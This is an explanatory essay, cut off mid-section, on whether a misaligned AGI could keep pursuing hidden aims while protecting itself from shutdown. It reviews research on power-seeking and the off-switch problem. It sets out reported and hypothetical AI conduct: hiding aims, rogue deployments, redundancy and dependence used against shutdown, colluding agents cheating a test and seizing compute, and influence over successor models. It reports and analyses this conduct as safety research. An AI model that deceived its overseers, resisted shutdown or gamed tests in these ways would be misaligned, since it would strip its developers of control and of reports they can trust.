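# Whether a misaligned AGI could stay autonomous in secret by insuring itself against shutdown

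## What the question asks

Some AI researchers think a very capable AI system could pursue aims its makers never intended for months or years before anyone found out, by behaving well, spreading its risks and earning more freedom to act. Others expect people to catch it or switch it off, or expect it to fail because it needs electricity, chips and repair crews. Still others think secrecy is the wrong thing to worry about.

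The question concerns a hypothetical system, a misaligned AGI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can apply general skills such as reasoning, memory and planning at or above human level on a wide range of real-world tasks. The argument about shutdown needs only a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Such a system is misaligned if it has aims its developers did not intend. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), imagines a system whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudges a share price, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Misaligned behaviour is competent work towards the wrong end, like an employee stealing from the company.

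A system can have "aims" whether or not it has feelings. For Carlsmith, it only needs to make and carry out plans using a model of the world, or do something close enough that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it has objectives.

An AGI is covertly autonomous if it keeps pursuing unintended aims without the knowledge or consent of the people responsible for it. It insures itself against shutdown by ensuring that no single human decision to switch it off would end that pursuit. The obvious method is redundancy, which means having more than one copy, site or source of support so that losing one is not fatal. Dependence can also offer some protection, since people hesitate to switch off something their business relies on.

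### Two ways of staying hidden

A system can hide the fact that it is running, or it can run in plain view and hide what it is running for.

The first kind is a rogue deployment. The term comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, whose *Progress Report* (2026) defines it as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, a group of AI agents might use a company's own computers for a project nobody assigned, while every employee believes those machines are idle. The second kind is hidden aims in an authorised system. For example, a laboratory might openly use an AI system to help design its next model, and the system might do good work while secretly favouring designs likely to share its own aims.

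People can find a rogue deployment by noticing that it uses computing power and electricity, since whoever pays for them may ask why. Hidden aims leave no such unexplained activity. To find them, someone has to learn what the system's aims are, and good conduct does not settle that, because a system with a reason to hide its aims would behave well too. Ngo and colleagues argue that common training methods make the difficulty worse, since developers reward models for behaviour that human judges like, and the judges can only assess what they see. In one early experiment they describe, developers wanted a robot claw to grab a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it looked to the judges as if it had. The claw was not plotting, but the experiment shows how training can reward the appearance of success.

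The two kinds can also combine, with an authorised system whose aims are hidden starting a rogue deployment later.

### What a shutdown would stop

A large AI model is stored as a set of files. These contain the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips, usually many working together in a data centre, a building that houses, powers and cools computers. The developer may own the data centre or rent capacity in someone else's. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, and if one stops, the stored weights can be used to start another.

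"Shutdown" can mean several things. Stopping a process ends one running copy. Withdrawing a model ends all its authorised use, though developers may well keep the weights. Closing a facility halts everything in the building, including the work of unrelated customers. Cutting the power has much the same effect and doesn't depend on the software responding. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Alan Turing's suggestion, in a 1951 radio address, that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Any of these methods can succeed completely and still leave a copy running somewhere else. They also all depend on someone having noticed a problem and having the authority to act on it.

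### Where the idea comes from

The worry that a machine might resist being turned off was developed into a detailed argument in the late 2000s. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 lecture, uses the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't play chess once it is turned off, so almost any plan that ends with it turned off scores badly by its own standard. It would also have reason to acquire resources, since more energy and matter help with almost any goal.

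Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom also argued that, for software, keeping its goals intact is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program can have exact duplicates and no particular copy need matter much. A system that reasoned this way would hedge against the end of its project. It might accept losing one copy, or even all of them, if something else carried the project on.

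Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea that a misaligned AI might wait before acting openly. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, researchers test a promising AI in a closed environment, see its behaviour improve as it gets smarter, and let it out. The system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it expects to win, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In one version, the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can only do this by being helpful and making money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and it may hide this idea if it is still too weak to carry it out. In another version, the AI does not protect itself and may be indifferent to its own end, because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals.

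Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came at the problem from the other side and asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know for certain. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or presses the switch. By assumption the robot wants whatever is best for the human. A rational human presses the switch only when U is negative, so waiting keeps the good cases and turns the bad ones into zeros. On average that is never worse than the alternatives:

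E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose, for example, that the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 6. If the human makes the wrong call a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act without asking when the human errs more than 40% of the time. A robot that is *certain* the action is good has nothing to learn by asking, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Disabling it is sometimes right, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the point to several other models of imperfect human judgement. In each, the robot leaves its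 switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

This result concerns a well-meaning robot, and little of it carries over to a misaligned AGI. The robot defers because it can learn about its own goal from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider the case where it learns nothing, because the human allows the action with a fixed probability p. Waiting is then worth pU, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A system with its own aims is much closer to that case. The original game also lasts only one round, whereas a system in hiding would face the choice repeatedly, and the 2025 paper leaves the repeated version to future work.

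### The theorem on optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes a version of instrumental convergence using Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The agent's actions move it among a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

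In a simple example, an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future and can settle in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Switched off" gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With a hundred states, including "switched off", and a hundred different rewards, the optimal policy would avoid shutdown in 99% of the arrangements. The actual theorem uses the same kind of counting but covers much more complicated environments, including ones with chance events. A tendency holds for "most" reward functions if, for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many reshufflings of those rewards favour it as oppose it.

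The paper's definition of power follows the same thinking. An agent has more power in a state the better it can do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3.

The assumptions are strong. The agent follows an optimal policy, though Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. It sees the whole state of its environment, which real agents seldom do. The result about shutdown applies to an agent that weighs the distant future as heavily as the present. Counting every reshuffling equally also ignores designers' efforts to pick good goals. Turner and colleagues concede this, but reply that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify. *Parametrically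 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that choose according to the expected utility of outcomes. Philosophers have since examined how much such arguments establish, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*.

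Even if the theorem is accepted in full, it does not imply secrecy, because an agent might avoid shutdown either by hiding or by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", and much of the disagreement about covert autonomy is over whether that condition would be met.

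### What the question takes for granted

Carlsmith's 2021 analysis sets out a longer argument, from powerful AI to catastrophe, in six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what power over people would get them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned ones will seek power in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

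The question about covert autonomy assumes the first two premises, since it starts with a system already built and in use. It replaces the third with the assumption that this system is misaligned, however hard alignment is in general. It leaves the fourth open and does not need the last two. A system could pursue hidden aims for a year even though its developers could stop it in an afternoon if they knew. That falls short of loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous general-purpose AI.

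The fourth premise is open because, as Carlsmith stresses, instrumental convergence is an empirical claim. A misaligned system might never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had steered it away from them. A 2025 essay by Carlsmith gives three conditions for an AI to go rogue. First, it must be able to plan and to stick to its plan. Second, it must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little reason to seek extra computers. Third, it must prefer going rogue to its best alternative, given the chance of success, how bad failure would be and whatever it dislikes doing along the way. Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet the first two conditions, or something close to them, by default. He finds the case for the third much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

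The views part on four questions:

- Would a misaligned AGI gain more by cooperating for a long time than by acting early, given that a successor model, the newer system that replaces it, might have different aims?
- How high is the hazard rate, meaning the chance in any given month that people discover or shut down a system that is still hidden?
- If people did decide on a shutdown, could they carry it out?
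- How long would upkeep dependence last, that is, the system's need for people to supply its power, chips, repairs and buildings?

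## The case that a patient system could last

People who think a misaligned AGI could last for months or years mostly don't imagine it fighting off attempts to stop it. They imagine a useful, well-behaved system that nobody sees much reason to stop. Put together from their writings, the argument goes like this:

1. While people can still switch the system off, open defiance invites them to do so.
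2. Good conduct earns trust, and people give a trusted system wider duties.
3. Redundancy limits what any one shutdown can achieve.
4. The more people rely on the system, the more it costs them to switch it off.
5. Time therefore favours the system.

Covert autonomy only requires the system to still be pursuing its own aims at the end of the month or year, and none of the premises in this list requires it to win a fight. But each premise depends on other assumptions, and the argument's defenders support some of those assumptions much better than others.

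### Why good behaviour might pay

Premise 1 holds if people notice open misconduct and act on it, and if the system expects them to. There is some evidence that they do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, recounts in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster of the company's computers so conspicuously that the security team quickly shut them down. The system must also care about results beyond its current task, which is Carlsmith's second condition for going rogue.

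Training might produce patience without anyone intending it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a huge range of difficult computer work and rewards it largely according to how good the work looks to human judges. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, and that this training is enough to produce an AI that can do frontier research by itself. She also assumes that Magma makes only a "naive" safety effort, which fixes everyday misbehaviour but includes no special precautions against a takeover.

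Alex learns a great deal about its own situation, including what its judges like and where they make mistakes. Whenever a false answer would please them more than a true one, Alex earns less reward by being honest. Cotra imagines that the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and that Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex would have scored better by lying about it. The strategy that earns the most reward is therefore to look good to the judges, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

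The damage is limited while Alex stays in the laboratory. Then Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies in the outside world, where they do research faster than people can follow. Cotra argues that at some point seizing control would bring Alex more reward than continuing to please its judges. She expects much the same if Alex has come to want something other than reward, since most aims are easier to pursue without human control. Even an Alex that sincerely wanted to help people would have had to play the training game to keep its scores up, so its record would look the same as that of an Alex with other motives.

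If Alex moves too early and Magma catches it, Magma's obvious response is to penalise what Alex did and search for similar cases. Cotra expects this to remove most detectable misbehaviour but also to "select for patience", because the version of Alex that scores best afterwards is one that avoids anything people might later punish. A system might therefore behave as premise 1 predicts without having reasoned that it should wait.

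The same penalties might teach Alex not to seize power. Some people Cotra has talked to think honesty or obedience is an especially simple strategy, which training would tend to find even if deceit would get slightly more reward. She considers this a "dangerous and brittle" thing to bet on. She also says the evidence could stay ambiguous for years. If researchers find less and less misbehaviour as models improve, their safety work may be succeeding, or the models may have learned to anticipate the tests.

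Cotra did not believe all her assumptions. She assumed racing and a naive safety effort to see what would happen without special precautions, and she called her exact story very unlikely. In her main forecast, AI improved more slowly and models divided more of the labour between them. The essay therefore supports the conditional claim that this kind of training, with only basic safeguards, would tend to produce systems with a reason to wait.

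Premise 2 holds only if people give a system responsibility based on its record, without being able to check its aims. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a fictional story in which this happens. By September 2027 a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It doesn't try to escape its data centre because, as long as it appears aligned, it will keep getting more responsibility, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. It plans to align Agent-5 to itself. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, because it is very good at the job and the company fears Chinese spies.

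Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens to them all the time during research. Bostrom made much the same point about software with exact duplicates. But the collective does try to preserve itself and expand its influence, for similar reasons to human organisations.

However, a system that spends nearly all its time on its employer's work is, to that extent, doing what its employer wants. If it never becomes safe to do anything else, its hidden aims make no practical difference. So premise 2 also requires that trust give the system something it can use. In the story, this is influence over Agent-5, which Agent-4 can gain with little departure from good behaviour because designing Agent-5 is its job.

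### What makes a system hard to unplug

Premises 3 and 4 concern the shutdown itself. Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut answered by listing six properties that can make any system, from a wildfire to a bank, hard to stop. A system can have more or less of each property, and enough of any one may make it hard to stop even without the others.

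| Property | How it obstructs a shutdown | How it can arise without any intent by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Companies compete to improve AI quickly |
| Imperceptibility | People do not see its power or its harmful ends in time | Researchers cannot yet read a large neural network's goals from its workings |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | Engineers routinely design out single points of failure |
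| Dependence | Stopping it would damage other things people value | Customers build their work, or their attachments, around it |
| Defence | It can resist or deter an attempt to disable it | People give it control of weapons, or laws and customs come to protect it |
| Expansionism | It grows or multiplies faster than people can remove it | People copy useful software and run it widely |

Sourbut thinks developers have a clear incentive to build in robustness, and a similar incentive to pursue rapidity and dependence, at least while they compete for customers. Developers' incentives for the other three are more mixed, though a system would have its own reasons to want them. They could also come about through human mistakes or malice, or because deep learning is so hard to inspect. Much of the case for premises 3 and 4 therefore doesn't depend on the system being misaligned. For example, an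 online service that keeps running when a data centre loses power already has some of the protection that a misaligned AGI would want.

For that protection to satisfy premise 3, the copies or sites must be able to fail separately. Suppose a system runs at five sites, and each attempt to clear a site has a 90% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of clearing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one investigation exposes every site and one remedy works on them all, the chance stays near 90%. Extra sites also give people more to find. If each site had a 10% chance of being noticed in a given year, people would have about a 41% chance of noticing at least one of the five.

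Copies of a single model run on the same weights, so they probably have much the same aims. Spreading them across several buildings protects the system against a fire or a power cut, but if the developer learns what the model is pursuing, the developer has reason to withdraw every authorised copy at once. Redundancy therefore helps most if the system's aims remain secret or if it has support that the developer doesn't control.

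Premise 4 holds only if someone with a say in the decision would lose by the shutdown and there is no good substitute for the system. Sourbut compares such systems to companies that are "too big to fail", and expects dependence to cause trouble before the other five properties do. Emotional attachment and misplaced concern for the AI's welfare might create as much pressure against a shutdown as money does. When people ask whether "we" can unplug a system, it might also be hard to say who "we" are, because the people who would lose by a shutdown may not be the ones exposed to the danger.

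In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers come to suspect Agent-4 and propose replacing it with Agent-3, an older and less capable model. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A company that believes it is in a race may reject a substitute that would be good enough for its customers.

Reliance protects a system with hidden aims much better than it protects a rogue deployment. If a company discovers an unauthorised group of agents, no customers will ask it to keep the agents running, because nobody relies on agents they don't know about. A rogue deployment might still benefit indirectly, if removing it meant halting computers that other people were using.

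### Whether time is on its side

The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. Even if a system is wise to wait and grows steadily harder to switch off, it might still lose because people find it first or replace it with a successor model that has other aims. Time favours the system only if its position improves faster than those dangers accumulate. Defenders of the argument give two main reasons to expect this: AI systems will become very numerous, and people will keep making better ones.

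Holden Karnofsky makes the argument from numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a large AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level system arrives in about 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

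10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or a little over 300 million years. That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each, over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware and do research on running more copies with the same hardware.

Each AI system in Karnofsky's scenario can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, but none is superintelligent. People occasionally catch individual systems misbehaving, but not often enough to make the world stop using AI. The rest mostly behave themselves, so their numbers and power keep growing. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the eve of a civil war, whose members avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they see a real chance of winning together.

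Karnofsky concedes that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them could probably find some way to become safe from shutdown. He discusses how in an appendix that he calls "necessarily speculative", and this is the weakest part of the argument. The arithmetic shows how many copies a company could run, but not that they would cooperate or could keep running if the company decided to shut them down. He also supposes, without arguing for it here, that the systems want to overthrow humanity. A companion essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, addresses why they might, and argues that if present methods led directly to powerful enough AI, they would probably lead to disaster without specific countermeasures.

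In her 2022 essay, Cotra argues most carefully for her claim that the motive comes from training. Her argument fits well with Karnofsky's, since a model like Alex would have the aims that he takes for granted. Both arguments concern authorised systems with hidden aims.

In August 2026, Cotra had just helped investigate an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to be working alone, had cooperated to cheat on a test. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that those agents had a motive to set up a rogue deployment if they could. They were short of time and had to persuade one another to give up their own chances for the sake of the group's experiments. A rogue deployment would have been a second group of agents, with no assigned tasks and no human attention, that could have worked on the cheating full time.

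From there her argument goes step by step:

1. Agents gain a foothold inside an AI company, using a small share of its computing power to run perhaps 100, 1,000 or 10,000 agents that no human knows about.
2. They weaken the company's ability to find and remove them.
3. The company, knowing nothing of this, keeps supplying computing power and training better models. In a period of fast progress, new ones might appear every few weeks.
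4. The rogue agents bring these newer models into the group, which makes it more capable and harder to dislodge.
5. The company hands over more and more of its research and operations to AI systems, including the compromised ones, until the group effectively controls the company and the development of later models.
6. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on those models too, which makes it possible for the group to seize hard power.

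For most of this sequence, the rogue group has little to do except stay where it is. Cotra describes it as hitching a ride on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The company willingly does most of the work because it wants better models. She therefore worries more about a deployment inside a leading AI company than about one that has escaped, because the company has far more computing power and the newest models.

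Cotra's six-month estimate applies only to the first step, establishing a covert, lasting rogue deployment. She thought agents might already be able to do this and, if not, quite likely would be within six months, by about the end of February 2027, unless the company's security improved dramatically. The estimate is about what agents will be capable of, not whether they will do it or when a takeover would happen. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but she was describing how serious it was.

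How hard it would be to establish such a deployment depends on a company's security, which Cotra says she has neither the expertise nor the access to judge fully. She grants that slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but she doesn't think a group would obviously get caught just because everything took twice as long. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, expects the rapid automation of AI research to begin only in the 2030s but still finds the basic story very worrying.

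The argument seems to depend most on the fourth step. If new models join the group, every improvement the company makes strengthens the group, and premise 5 looks plausible. If they have different aims and decline to join, or report what they find, each becomes another capable monitor the group has to get past. Cotra has some evidence for her view, since none of the agents in the July incident reported the cheating to a human. But all 1,200 were doing similar work, and Patel suggests that their shared training and instructions made them likely to think alike. A later model might have less in common with them.

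### Stories and evidence

A sceptic could fairly object that most of this is storytelling. Magma, OpenBrain and the 300 million copies are all imaginary, and a detailed story can feel more likely than it is. If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%.

Karnofsky answers that his scenarios are examples and that the general worry doesn't depend on any one of them. He argues that a huge population of capable AIs working together would be dangerous even if every route he describes were blocked, because they could look for others. This reasonably answers an objection to a particular detail, but it gives less support to the premises, because at least one route still has to work.

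*AI 2027* replies that being concrete is useful. It calls its own project an "impossible task" but compares it to the way the US military plays out possible wars over Taiwan. Working through a whole sequence of events raises questions that a general argument can skip, and other people can check the predictions later. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It also points out that one of its authors wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and US controls on chip exports.

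In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters compare the scenario's first year with what happened. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier. These comparisons and updates test how well they predict the speed of AI progress, which matters to the argument, but a good record on speed is weak evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would hide its aims, or for how long.

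The story is also a weaker illustration of lasting secrecy than its reputation suggests. OpenBrain's monitors begin to suspect Agent-4 the month it appears. They find that it does better at some safety research when they disturb its workings, as if it had been holding back, and that its internal activity suggests it is thinking about deception and takeover more than its work requires. A month later, a whistleblower gives the story to the press. Agent-4 then stays in use because its employer hesitates, so it is relying on premise 4 and no longer on concealment. The story has two endings, and in one of them, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

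In her 2022 essay, Cotra replies that nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a model a real opportunity to take power and see whether it did. People have to reason from simplified cases and from the behaviour of weaker systems. She thought that making her story more realistic would alter its conclusion only if it changed one of her three assumptions. That makes the argument easier to attack, because critics can focus on those assumptions. The argument does not cover a company that monitored its models closely and held back the dangerous ones.

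Since August 2026, the argument's defenders have also been able to cite a real event, the July incident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Platformer, wrote that readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as a story. The incident weakens one version of the objection, that AI agents would never organise themselves for a long project nobody had assigned. It gives much less support to the claim that a system could be patient. Cotra told Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents barely thought about people and put their effort into fooling an automated scorer.

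She thinks this indifference was probably an accident. The agents had read a paper about their test that led them to expect an AI to check their work. If they had expected human checkers, she believes, they would probably have tried about as hard to deceive people. She would like researchers to run more experiments on the main model involved, but OpenAI has withdrawn it and says no one can evaluate it.

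## The case that it would be caught or cut off

Critics of this picture point to how much has to go right for the system:

1. It hides well enough to get established.
2. If people find part of what it is doing, the rest survives the search that follows.
3. It keeps its support, meaning the computers it runs on, the money or permissions behind them, and any people or AI systems that help it.
4. It eventually learns to do without people, who could otherwise still cut it off.

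Failure at any step may end it, so the chance of complete success is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

P(2 | 1) is the chance that a system passes step 2 if it has already passed step 1. If each factor is 70%, the system has only about a 24% chance of passing every step.

A defender of the patient system can reply that the later factors should be higher than the first, because the steps are not independent. A system clever enough to hide from its developer is probably also good at surviving a search. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of system, a strong one that passes each step 95% of the time and a weak one that passes each step 45% of the time. The average pass rate for each step is still 70%, but the chance of passing all four rises to about 43%. But dependence can also hurt the system, because once people have found part of it, they know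 to look for the rest, and its helpers have a reason to abandon it.

The chain also describes only one attempt. If fifty systems each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. Real attempts would not be independent, since developers learn from the ones they catch, but Cotra worries that the resulting training may teach later models to be patient.

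More importantly, a system doesn't need all four steps to last a year. If nobody discovers anything, it doesn't have to survive a search, and it can let people keep maintaining its hardware. The argument that all four steps must succeed is therefore much stronger against permanent independence than against a system hiding its aims for a year.

No one has good numbers to put into such a chain of probabilities either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom), the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, into four component probabilities and calls calibrating them "a daunting task". Its illustrative values are chosen to fit experts' overall guesses, which run from 0% to almost 100%. A chain of probabilities can make an assumption easier to see, but people can adjust the numbers to get nearly any answer.

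### What RAND found about extinction

Researchers at RAND, a US organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined a more extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

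Researchers have examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, but industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could be if the AI evaded international monitoring.

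From this work, the team identified four things a hostile AI would need and concluded that its project would fail if it lacked any of them. A system trying only to keep its aims hidden for a year would need much less.

| What extinction would require | What a year of hidden aims would require |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Any lasting aim its developers did not intend |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Continued use of the computers it already runs on |
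| The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions long enough | Concealment for the year, with help only if its authorised work does not give it what it needs |
| The ability to carry on without human support | Nothing extra, while people keep maintaining its hardware |

The study therefore supports the critics' view that the final goal is difficult to reach, but it provides little evidence about how long a system could last before reaching it. Vermeer doesn't rule out the final goal, since he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

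The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would have no need to hurry once people had lost control, and could take billions of years to carry out its plans. This weakens any argument that relies on the AI running out of time. But the reply applies only after people have lost control, and a hidden AI would have to reach that point while people could still stop it.

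### Why more protection means more to find

Insuring against shutdown makes hiding harder, because each extra copy, account or helper gives investigators something else to notice. A copy runs on a machine that somebody owns and pays for, and an account leaves records with the company that supplied it. Human and AI helpers may report what they have seen. Copies that work together must also communicate, so finding one may help people find the others.

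A system could avoid most of this by staying in one place with no helpers, but then a single discovery could finish it.

The dilemma is less severe for an authorised system with hidden aims. Its developer may run thousands of copies for commercial reasons, and nobody finds them suspicious, but the developer can also withdraw them all. The developer controls most of the support the system can get without exposing itself further, and the system starts to leave traces when it looks for support elsewhere. Influence over a successor model, like Agent-4's over Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, might be an exception. Even then, people have a chance to test the successor before they rely on it.

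Defenders who find nothing in a March inspection can also look again in April, perhaps with a better tool, while the system may not survive a single discovery that reveals its aims.

An intruder that has got into a system and needs to stay for a year has to get past every later search. People who work on security often describe the opposite asymmetry, in which the defender has to succeed every time, and that is a fair description of keeping an intruder out. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports their comparison of controlling a superintelligence to cybersecurity, where defences must hold against every odd case that an intelligent adversary might exploit.

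However, the defenders' advantage depends on what happens after they discover something or miss it. OpenBrain sees warning signs in the month Agent-4 appears and keeps using it anyway, so being discovered may do the system little harm if nobody acts. And catching the system in April makes up for missing something in March only if it can't do irreversible damage in between.

A capable system would also choose when to act. It might stay quiet while people were searching hard, or abandon concealment once it expected to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Critics can answer that it can only time this well if it knows how close investigators are to finding it. If it guesses wrong, it either waits too long or acts while it is still weak. Even searches that find nothing might therefore help, by making a system act before it is ready.

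### Every obstacle is a chance to stop it

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control and takes over the world. Kraus reads the story as a list of opportunities to stop Sable. More cautious researchers might have followed up the early warning signs. Better security at the company might have prevented the escape, and better security at biological laboratories might have prevented the plague that Sable starts. Cheap, fast language models could also read a more advanced system's outputs, memories and emails for signs of malice.

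Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Even a superintelligence would face billions of people who didn't want it to take over, and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than they expect and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

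This disagreement matters a great deal for the conjunction argument, because adding AI monitors quickly improves the odds of catching something if they fail independently, but ten monitors that share a flaw or a motive may be little better than one. The agents' silence in the July 2026 incident is some reason to worry about shared failures, although nobody had assigned the agents to watch each other.

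Kraus also doubts that the world would be as careless as it is in the story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, from the start. Yet its developer does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI even after years of plague. Kraus expects that a society with AI this capable would already have been through many visible shocks, some of which might have led to tighter rules. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus says would take a book of its own to assess.

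Their better reply is that safeguards that worked on every AI too weak to kill everyone might fail on the first one strong enough to do it. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp jump in capability, and that gradual progress would let people improve their safeguards with each generation. Gradual progress would help, but a safeguard could still fail without first showing signs of weakness.

### Whether capability brings power

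Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader reason to expect people to stay in charge. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. A long chain of events separates a more capable model from an effect on the world. Companies have to build products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

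Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, in a passage of *AI as Normal Technology* quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A model that suddenly became much better at planning would still have only the permissions and machines it had the day before. To get more, it would have to persuade someone to grant them or take them unnoticed, and either attempt could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

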